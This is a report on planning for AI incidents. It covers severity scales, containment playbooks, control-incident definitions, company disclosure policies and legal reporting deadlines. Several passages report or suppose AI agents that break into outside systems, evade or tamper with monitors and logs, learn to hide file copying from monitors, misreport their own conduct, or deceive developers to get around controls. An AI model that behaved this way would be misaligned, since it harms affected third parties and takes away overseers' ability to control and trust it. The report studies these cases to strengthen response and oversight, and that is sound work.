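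The coalition's list of incident types includes falling accuracy, harmful outputs and bias, but the six sample playbooks cover only attacks: poisoned training data, prompt injection, two kinds of attack on an AI system's memory, planted documents in the sources a system searches, and stolen cloud credentials. In-Q-Tel reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis involved no attacker. That analysis predates chatbots that can issue refunds, and companies have reasons to keep attacks quiet, so the true share of incidents without an attacker is probably lower today. Still, a company that adopted only these playbooks would have no plan for the retailer's wrong refusals.

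Two other publications from 2025 are also about security. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, produced an incident response guide for teams that defend generative-AI applications. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related attacks and weaknesses with the government. An engineer would need another plan to contain the incident.

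### Ten practices for AI agents in laboratories

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers incidents that begin with the AI system itself. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. One of the recommendations is a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it, which is close to a library of playbooks that run automatically.

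Six parts of the guidance matter most for plans.

Organisations should set indicators, criteria and scores for the severity of near misses as well as incidents. The agencies provide no scale and list severity scores as an area for future work, so two laboratories may score the same event differently.

Drills should cover detection, recovery and reporting as well as the response, so that teams practise deciding when to restart a system and not only shutting it down.

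Investigators should keep as evidence the model's weights, its intermediate versions from training, the environment it ran in, its network logs, and the actions that controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. According to a summary in the National Law Review, humans should also verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Both checks protect against a model that misreports its own conduct or shares a blind spot with the model under investigation.

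Under a shutdown policy, systems should automatically stop the affected agent's run and pause similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Such cases are useful triggers when severity is unknown, because they require no evidence of harm and because a laboratory that can no longer monitor an agent can't estimate severity.

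Before restarting the system, an organisation should rebuild from versions it has verified, confirm that logs, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and record the remaining risk it accepts. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps. Because the record is fixed, engineers can repeat this test reliably, but a monitor that catches the recorded sequence may still miss a variation on it.

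Fixing an incident that happens during training can make the next one harder to spot. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it copying files, the model may learn to stop copying files, or it may learn to copy them in a way the monitor misses. The agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor hide it.

A laboratory should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including systems the agent only passed through to reach others. It should meet its legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and NSA. Where appropriate, it should also share details with the public as early as feasible.

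### A definition that depends on the cause

The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. A *near miss* is an event that had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. Control incidents can include unauthorised payments or movements of machinery as well as computer break-ins.

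An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent deletes files because of a command planted in a web page, the agencies count the deletion as instructed, so it is not a control incident. They publish the practices as a complement to NIST's existing guidance on cyberattacks, which would cover many such cases.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion. He also objects that the practices are written for laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. These victims had no agent to shut down. He says one laboratory notified an affected government 84 days after a breach and another took about four months to confirm one, while many organisations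 keep logs for only 90 days. A victim may therefore have deleted its evidence before anyone notifies it.

His point about outside victims is fair, although it is a complaint about scope. The agencies tell laboratories to notify victims but offer little on what a victim should do next. He advises companies to write notification terms into contracts with AI suppliers, keep their own logs for longer, and cancel any access the agent obtained on their systems, because a laboratory can cancel only the credentials it controls. He sells security services, so he stands to gain if companies worry about this, but his advice costs little to follow.

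Because the definition excludes prompt injection, it suits a report written weeks later better than a decision about which plan to open. A responder who sees an agent deleting files cannot tell whether it is following a planted command until somebody has read everything the agent read. The press release adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026), which would seem to include an agent obeying a planted command.

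NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026) came out in early November and reports on the agency's May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. NIST's next steps include updating Special Publication 800-61, its general incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the update may follow the split that Raunak and Cihon proposed, with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a Part B for misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans a standing group where organisations can compare experiences, and may revise its logging guidance.

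Part B would cover incidents like the retailer's. But the two parts are again divided by cause, so a company that organises its own plans the same way will need a common first page for incidents that could belong to either.

### Three ways to choose a plan

A company can index its plans by suspected cause, by visible symptom, or by the containment action needed.

Plans indexed by cause, such as "training data poisoning", give the most specific repair instructions. They work well when the cause is obvious, for instance when an attacker has announced it. Otherwise, the engineer has to diagnose the incident before she can choose a plan. She will tend to choose the plan for the first cause she thinks of, and each step she completes makes that diagnosis feel more certain.

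A night-shift worker with no knowledge of AI can use the first complaint alone to find the right plan if plans are indexed by symptom, such as "the chatbot reveals personal data". But one symptom can have several causes, as Chen and colleagues found in Microsoft's records, so the plan must either branch or stay vague about the repair. Some harms also have no distinct symptom. For example, a slightly biased chatbot looks much like an unbiased one until someone compares thousands of its decisions.

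The third index starts from what the company can switch off. Saul (2026), of Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree for each AI system before any incident. The tree should show what the team can isolate without breaking the service, which gives the list of responses, and what would be lost by doing nothing, which is close to L in the threshold formula. Because the tree describes the system, it stays useful in an incident that nobody imagined. However, it goes out of date whenever the system changes, and it doesn't cover repairs or whom to notify.

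Such a tree is harder to draw for agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that cutting off one machine may not stop an agent that holds credentials for several connected services. The tree for an agent should therefore branch on permissions as well as machines, showing which credentials the team can revoke and what each one gives access to.

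These methods suit different stages of the same incident. Matching by symptom works best at the start, because the symptom is known first. Responders can then use the decision tree to choose a containment step, and choose a repair once they have evidence of the cause.

### One symptom and three causes

A customer asks a retailer's chatbot about her parcel, and it gives her a stranger's name, address and order. The engineer on duty can think of three explanations.

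The first possible cause is a storage fault. The system stores recent answers and reuses them to save time, and a bug caused it to send one customer an answer meant for another. The second is that the chatbot's access is too broad. It reads the order database through an account that can open any customer's record, and it opened the wrong one, either by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it. The third is memorisation. The retailer trained the model further on old support conversations, and the model repeated one of them.

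| Cause | Evidence for it | Step that stops this cause alone | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage fault | The same answer went to the stranger earlier | Stop reusing stored answers | Tie each stored answer to one account |
| Access too broad | The database log shows the chatbot opening the stranger's record in this conversation | Withdraw the chatbot's access to the database | Limit the chatbot to the records of the customer who is logged in |
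| Memorisation | Neither log explains it, and the text appears in the training conversations | Return to the model from before that training | Remove personal data and train again |

Each of the three narrow steps deals with only one of the three causes. Withdrawing database access, for example, does not remove addresses that are already in stored answers or in the model.

Suppose the chatbot is exposing 30 customers an hour, and the engineer puts the storage fault at 50%, the access fault at 30% and memorisation at 20%. If she selects plans by cause, she applies the narrow step for the storage fault, waits an hour to see whether the leak continues, and tries the next step if it does. There is a 50% chance that the leak stops at once, a 30% chance that it runs for another hour and a 20% chance that it runs for two. On average it runs for 0.7 hours and exposes 21 more customers, and in the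 worst case it exposes 60. An hour's wait is optimistic, because she finds out that the leak has continued only if someone complains or she reads the replies herself.

Taking the chatbot offline stops all three possible causes at once, along with any she has not thought of. The leak does irreversible harm, so the threshold for taking this step is low. She could instead apply all three narrow steps together and keep the chatbot answering general questions. That is a good second stage, but it takes longer than taking the chatbot offline, and changing three parts of the system before saving its state may destroy the evidence needed to tell the causes apart.

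The plans for all three causes can therefore open with the same steps:

1. Block customers from reaching the chatbot, but leave its servers running. A restart could erase the stored answers, and with them the proof of a storage fault.
2. Copy the conversation, the stored answers and the database log, and record the model version and instructions in use. Restrict access to the copies, which contain the leaked data.
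3. Check that the stranger exists. If no customer has that name and address, the chatbot probably made them up, and the incident becomes a wrong answer instead of a leak.
4. Search saved replies for names or addresses that do not belong to the customer who was logged in. This search works whatever the cause, and gives the first real estimate of scale.
5. Tell the company's privacy lawyer, who decides whether a legal deadline has started, and ask the model's supplier whether other customers have seen the same thing.

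The plans diverge only after these shared steps. In CACAO's terms, the shared steps would be one playbook ending in a condition that opens one of three others. If the database log shows that the chatbot opened the stranger's record, the engineer follows the plan for broad access and has someone check the conversation for planted instructions. She can let the chatbot answer general questions again that night with all three narrow steps in place. The steps for the storage fault and memorisation should stay until she has used the logs to rule out those causes, because there may be more than one fault.

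The incident's official category may stay undecided for days, but the first five steps don't depend on it. If the chatbot opened the record unprompted, against a policy limiting it to the customer's own data, the event could count as a control incident, depending on how significant it was. If an attacker tricked the chatbot into opening it, the event would be a cybersecurity incident. The storage fault would be an ordinary software bug.

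### When no plan fits

No library covers every incident, so a company also needs a default plan for those that match none of the listed plans. It can be one page long, and it should name who leads, let that person take any reversible containment step in the decision tree, and set a time for reviewing the decision. OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts is one way to set that time.

The most important instruction in a default plan is to save evidence before trying to explain what happened. The plan for a familiar incident lists which logs matter, but nobody knows this for an unfamiliar one, and a responder with a theory will save only what bears on it. If she suspects an attack, she may copy the network logs and let the system overwrite the model's stored conversations, when those contained the evidence she needed. With an AI system that loss can be permanent, because the failure is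 often hard to reproduce.

A simple way to follow the rule is to keep two columns in the incident record, one for observations, such as "at 21:04 the chatbot gave customer A the address of customer B", and one for explanations, with the name of the person who proposed each. A new responder can then read the observations without adopting the first explanation. If the system is an agent, its own account of why it acted belongs in the second column. That account may be right, but responders need to check it against logs that the agent could not alter.

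Saving everything delays the repair and can conflict with privacy rules that require a company to delete personal data or never collect it. The National Law Review advises settling that conflict with existing retention schedules before an incident. The retailer could set a standing rule that an open incident suspends the deletion of chatbot logs for 30 days, that two named people can read them, and that deletion then resumes unless the head of operations extends the hold.

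The default plan should also make it hard for responders to keep using it. If it permits only broad containment, a pharmacy customer who needs an urgent refill is as badly off in a minor unfamiliar incident as in a severe familiar one. At each review, the leader should ask whether any existing plan now fits, even partly, and whether a narrower step would do. The company O'Brien and colleagues describe could impose its limit without cutting off emergency services because it had listed the exempt customers beforehand. The retailer can prepare a similar list for refills, which would be useful even if the company never predicts its next incident.

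## Severity levels, escalation triggers and reporting deadlines in company policy and law

The retailer's invented plan names who may restrict the chatbot or take it offline. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish far less about who may do what. Their public policies have many pages on dangerous capabilities but only a few paragraphs on incidents, and most have no severity scale. Legislators have set deadlines, some as short as 24 hours, for reporting certain incidents to governments, and a response plan has to meet them even while the incident's severity is unknown.

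### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under Californian and EU law. The framework's incident section is about two pages long and summarises a longer internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A second internal plan covers cybersecurity.

OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators, journalists, or a review of activity on its platform or elsewhere. Staff then use the internal plan to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident if necessary and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. The company then works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective. Staff also check whether a law or voluntary commitment requires an outside report and, if so, use the findings to file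 it by the deadline.

OpenAI keeps the severity levels private, along with the criteria for each and the roles that may pause or shut down a system. The framework has numbered tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but these rank what a model can do, not how severe an incident is. For example, a model reaches the second cyber tier if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. An incident can be trivial even if it involves a top-tier model, and a bottom-tier model can cause a serious one, such as a leak of a million addresses.

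Other plan writers should follow OpenAI's internal plan in using broad definitions that suit quick decisions and leaving for later analysis whether an incident meets a legal definition. An engineer who sees an agent copying files at night can then act without first knowing how California defines a critical safety incident.

The framework describes gathering material for a report from the "investigation and remediation phase", but several legal deadlines run from when a company first learns of an incident, and investigations can take weeks. Somebody who knows the deadlines therefore has to join at triage, so that the legal analysis doesn't come too late.

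The most specific trigger OpenAI has made public is a 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts, which appears in its account of the Hugging Face incident but not in the framework.

### What the other developers publish

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. These conditions are escalation triggers of a sort, but they depend on test results. For example, a company might find in testing that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and hold it back until the safeguards are good enough. But an incident in a model already in use often starts with something that no test predicted.

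Anthropic's policy used to include explicit promises about such incidents. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, the company promised to run exercises and to write procedures for three kinds of emergency: reaching a capability threshold during training, a security incident involving a model's weights, and severe weaknesses in released models. The procedures for the third were to include restricting access if nothing milder would work.

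Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because its main principle is flexibility and Anthropic can change it at any time. Version 3.0 does give veto points to the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but these concern big advances in capability and wouldn't help an engineer handling an incident overnight. Anthropic has revised the policy again since. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two capability thresholds and to how the company prepares, redacts and reviews such reports. An outsider would be unwise to treat the 2025 promises as binding.

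Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses the phrase "response plan" differently from this report, to mean the safeguards the company would apply to a model nearing a critical capability level. At that level, the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without those safeguards.

Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, has moderate, high and critical thresholds based on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

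xAI came closest to publishing an incident plan. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it listed steps it might take on learning of an imminent and seriously harmful event. It would alert law enforcement, cut off the user accounts involved and, if leaving the system running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, shut it down completely until it had a more targeted response. The plan for the leaked addresses follows the same order. But the trigger is a catastrophe in the making, so the list gives no help with an incident that looks minor and may not be, and xAI describes the steps as possibilities.

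### Two outside audits

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

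One criterion is whether a company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. It is one of 65, so a company could have an excellent incident plan and still score under 20% overall. The results for governance as a whole are more informative, because they cover who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that matched the best practice on each criterion would score 75%, the widest such gap in the study. Writing down who may shut off a model is a governance task that needs no new science. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while AI risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing.

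They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has listed yet, and a library of plans is also weakest against those risks.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, that the scoring involved judgement, and that a published commitment may not match what a company does. A plan outside the framework, such as OpenAI's internal one, would earn little credit.

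The second audit was narrower. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, looked for *containment plans* at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Guidelight used the term for a protocol, prepared in advance, that a company starts when it detects a model trying to get around human control. The plan should state which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut it down completely. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Guidelight used only public material and also assessed logging and monitoring, independent audits, and whether a company had stopped systems after repeated violations.

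Guidelight gave OpenAI the highest score for containment plans, 3 out of 5, and gave Anthropic and Meta the lowest. It credited OpenAI for pausing workloads, including training and internal use, several times after incidents, although the company had published no formal plan for the future. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was surprised at how little the companies disclose about what they would do if they lost control of a model.

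Anthropic therefore came first in one audit and joint last on the main question of the other. The audits measured different things, and Stelling and colleagues published theirs before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Guidelight also noted that Anthropic's August risk report does not list restricting a model's deployment among the possible outcomes of a misalignment incident. (*Misalignment* is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.)

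The score of 3 out of 5 combines two kinds of evidence. OpenAI has paused its systems several times, which shows that it can stop them and has been willing to. A written plan wouldn't show that. But outsiders can't tell from past pauses what would trigger the next one.

### Why companies say little

In response to Guidelight's findings, a Google spokesperson said the report did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. OpenAI said it had a procedure for limiting access, pausing workloads and shutting a model down completely, and that it had already used the procedure. Meta declined to say whether it had an internal plan and pointed to its existing risk-assessment system. Anthropic said that if it detected a model trying to evade control, it would assess the risk to decide whether containment was appropriate.

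Anthropic's reply puts assessment before containment. Under the cost-loss rule, that is usually the wrong order when containment is a minor, reversible step. Ending a long training run costs more, so it could justify a short assessment first. The reply doesn't distinguish between these cases. A quick assessment during a temporary pause might satisfy everyone.

Companies also have legal reasons for saying little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer who founded Metaverse Law, told reporters that very specific public promises could lead to false-advertising lawsuits if a company broke them. For example, a retailer that advertised "we will pause our chatbot within 30 minutes of any alert" and took 45 would give a plaintiff an easy case.

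California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, adds to this pressure. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine for violating one's own framework can reach $1 million, and that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises to act within half an hour, so a law meant to encourage disclosure can give companies a reason to be vague.

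SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it explains the redactions in general terms and keeps the full text for five years. A company could therefore write precise triggers, publish only the outline and let a regulator or auditor check the numbers. It could also publish its plan as a dated description of current practice and use the word "will" only for the few steps it is sure of.

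### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a system for tracking, investigating and publicly disclosing misalignment, which the company announced on 16 September 2026 together with six reports on earlier cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company had previously disclosed cases ad hoc, often waiting until it could collect several into one report. Critics had faulted it for slow disclosure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test.

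Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected. They assign the case to one of three tracks. The table is based on Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
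| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require notifying third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

These tracks sort cases by how much work remains, not directly by severity. A serious case goes on the fast track if staff understand it at once, while even a trivial one goes on the slow track if it is hard to explain. The worst cases will still tend to be slow, because they are complicated and involve outsiders. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident, which it has called its most severe of the kind (Asianet Newsable), would have gone on the slowest track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026).

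Sorting incidents by the work they require helps while severity is uncertain, because staff can usually tell within a day how much they still have to find out, long before they can tell how much harm has occurred. It also means that nobody gains time by arguing the severity down. But a team that would rather not publish can argue that its case is complex and then take as long as it likes on the slow track.

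OpenAI could close that gap by requiring a short notice within six business days on every track. The notice would state that an investigation is open and which kinds of system it involves. The framework already allows most of this, since OpenAI intends to disclose cases even before it has finished investigating and fixing them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If a notice would reveal a security hole that somebody could still exploit, the company could leave out that detail and still meet the deadline.

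OpenAI's own staff make the final decision to publish. The company hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. For now the tracks are a voluntary promise to the public, and they don't replace any legal deadline. Twelve business days is at least 16 calendar days, so a company that waited for the second track to finish before telling California would miss the state's 15-day limit.

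### The legal clocks

Four sets of rules matter most to AI developers. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring. The EU's Code of Practice covers companies that make the most capable general-purpose models and have chosen to sign it to comply with the act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models.

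| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | When the clock starts | Staged report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | When the provider or the business using the system becomes aware of the incident. The report is due sooner if a causal link is established or reasonably likely | Yes, an incomplete first report is allowed |
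| EU Code of Practice | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" (defined below) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | Yes, the developer may amend its first report |
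| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Reasonable belief or determination (see below) | A short, plain statement is enough for the first report |

Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, on which it depends. It will therefore have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, when those rules start to apply to uses such as hiring. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Code of Practice already applies to its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

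Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can see internal plans could determine whether a company that publishes no plan has one, which Guidelight could not.

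California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth kind requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

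The law may not require a report on an agent that breaks into another company's server and hurts nobody. If the agent also hid its actions from its developer, the developer has to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which an engineer can't know in the first hour. Under the Code of Practice, the same break-in could count as a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline, if the model falls under the EU's rules. Staff at a company subject to both need a separate checklist question for each. Exercises have also found other incidents that legal triggers miss.

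None of these four sets of rules would have applied to the retailer's 400 wrong refusals, because the retailer doesn't develop models and deciding on refunds isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. But if the customers were in the EU, data-protection law would require the retailer to report the leak of a customer's address within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer could supply the details in phases.

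### When the clock starts

Suppose a company's monitor flags an agent on Monday. By Tuesday evening, investigators think the agent probably deceived its operators. On Friday, a committee concludes that it did and that the case qualifies as a critical safety incident. A 72-hour reporting deadline falls on Friday evening if it is counted from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but on the following Monday if it is counted from when the company determines that one has occurred.

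Sources differ on when the reporting deadline in New York's law starts to run. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the clock started when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, her office said developers had 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. A plan should assume the earlier start, since there is no fine for reporting a few days early.

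If a reporting deadline runs from a company's own determination, the company can delay it while severity is uncertain, for example by postponing a committee meeting. A deadline that runs from awareness avoids this problem but can force the company to report something it doesn't yet understand. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a talk at its May workshop, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The slides also present the information-sharing programme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would have to meet the deadlines, so the warning isn't disinterested.

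The worry is still reasonable, because a wrong first report can mislead a regulator, alarm customers and tie up the people who should be containing the incident. The slides' related point, that a duty to report does not give a company the ability to respond, is harder to dispute. Staged reports address most of the worry about analysis. If the first report needs only the time, the system involved and the known effects, one lawyer can write it in an hour while the engineers work.

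The plan's incident record should have separate lines for when anyone in the company first learned of the problem and when someone assigned a severity level. A lawyer can then calculate every deadline from the same record, whichever of the two times a law counts from.

Under Article 73, a provider that has not yet told the authorities also may not investigate in a way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A rollback meant to stop harm is different from an investigation, but an engineer who rolls back and then experiments on the live system could easily break this rule. Copying the system's state first, as in the plan for the address leak, protects her whether her changes count as containment or investigation.

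### Provisional classification in EU financial rules

The fullest legal model for handling an uncertain first estimate of severity comes from finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents in their computer systems. Two sets of detailed rules, from 2024 and 2025, define "major" and set the reporting deadlines. DORA applies to a bank whose AI system fails, though not to AI developers as such.

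An incident is major if it affects a critical service and also meets at least two of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10% of the customers who use the service, or more than 100,000 customers, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value |
| Reputation | Any impact, such as press coverage or repeated complaints from different customers |
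| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Losses that harm the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory duties |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

The first row also includes thresholds for other financial firms and for especially important clients. Malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data loss needs no second threshold, so the rules treat an intrusion as serious before anyone knows what the intruder took. If two or more small incidents within six months seem to have the same root cause and would together meet the criteria, the firm must treat them as one major incident.

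The timetable has three stages:

1. The firm sends an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
2. It sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and an update once normal service resumes.
3. It sends a final report within a month of the last intermediate report.

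Where exact figures aren't available for the first two, the firm gives estimates.

Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter starts rejecting valid card payments after an update at 08:45 on a Monday. The bank notices at 09:00 and restores the old version at 10:30, so the downtime stays under two hours. Customers have complained repeatedly, which meets one threshold. At 13:00 an analyst estimates that the fault affected 60,000 of the 500,000 customers who use the service, or 12%, which meets a second threshold and makes the incident major. The bank has until 17:00 to notify its supervisor. If it does so at 16:00, the intermediate report is due by 16:00 on Thursday.

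On Wednesday a full count finds only 20,000 affected customers, or 4%. The incident now meets only one threshold, so the bank tells the supervisor that it is reclassifying the incident as non-major, which closes the case. The bank may reclassify an incident only if it never met the criteria. A major incident that the bank has since fixed stays major, much as Facebook's severity levels recorded an incident's worst point.

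The first estimate can also be too low. If Monday's estimate had been 4% and the count at 09:30 on Wednesday had found 12%, the bank would have had four hours, until 13:30, to send its first notification. The 24-hour limit doesn't penalise an honest early underestimate, but it also gives a slow firm some room to avoid looking closely.

These rules give the first estimate a defined legal status, so the bank can act on 12%, revise the figure later, and formally withdraw the incident if the estimate turns out wrong. California lets a developer amend its report but has no procedure for withdrawing an incident that turned out not to qualify, so a cautious lawyer may wait until she is sure before reporting. The Code of Practice is closer to DORA because it requires updates at fixed intervals, but its triggers are descriptions such as "serious harm", without numbers.

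Numerical thresholds have drawbacks, especially for AI. DORA's thresholds suit banks because they know who their customers are and can count failed payments. Nobody can count an AI system's wrong medical answers the same way. An agent that escapes its limits inside a laboratory may affect no customers, so it would score close to zero on DORA's measures. Any fixed threshold also tempts people to stop counting just before they reach it.

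An AI version would need different measures, which for agents could be the number of outside systems reached, the number of credentials used without permission, and the hours monitoring was not working. Responders can often get these from logs on the first day, before they know whether anyone has been harmed, though an agent that tampers with its logs would make all three unreliable. The US agencies have not supplied a scale, so for now each laboratory would have to choose its own numbers.

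## Stress tests and exercises for AI incident plans

A company can test its triggers and severity levels before it needs them, either by applying them to past incidents on paper or by having staff respond to an invented one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) is the most detailed paper test for AI so far. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases.

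The three outcomes are about governments, not companies. *Escalate* means countries have to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means the incident needs no international response. A discarded incident could still be an emergency for the company involved.

### Eight criteria

An assessor works through the criteria in order and stops once one of them settles the outcome.

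| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard. If the evidence is thin, keep the case open and gather more |
| 2. Scope | Do existing laws exclude the field, as many do for the military? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction? Have a dangerous model's weights leaked, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unsure it can stop the system? | If any answer is yes, escalate at once |
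| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5a. Type of harm | Has harm occurred in any of ten categories, such as physical harm or privacy? | If not, skip to criterion 6 |
| 5b. Severity | Has harm in any one category reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Does the harm cross borders, or does stopping it need action abroad? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
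| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Could a narrowly avoided incident have reached level 4, and could it happen elsewhere? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

Gomez and colleagues chose these criteria from 27 candidates in AI law, incident databases and older fields such as public health. They rejected intent as a criterion because responders can rarely establish it early. The US agencies' definition of a control incident has the same problem.

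Criterion 3 applies before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may know that someone stole a copy of its model's weights but can't see what the thief does with them, so a rule that required a confirmed injury could delay the report until it was useless. The idea comes from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

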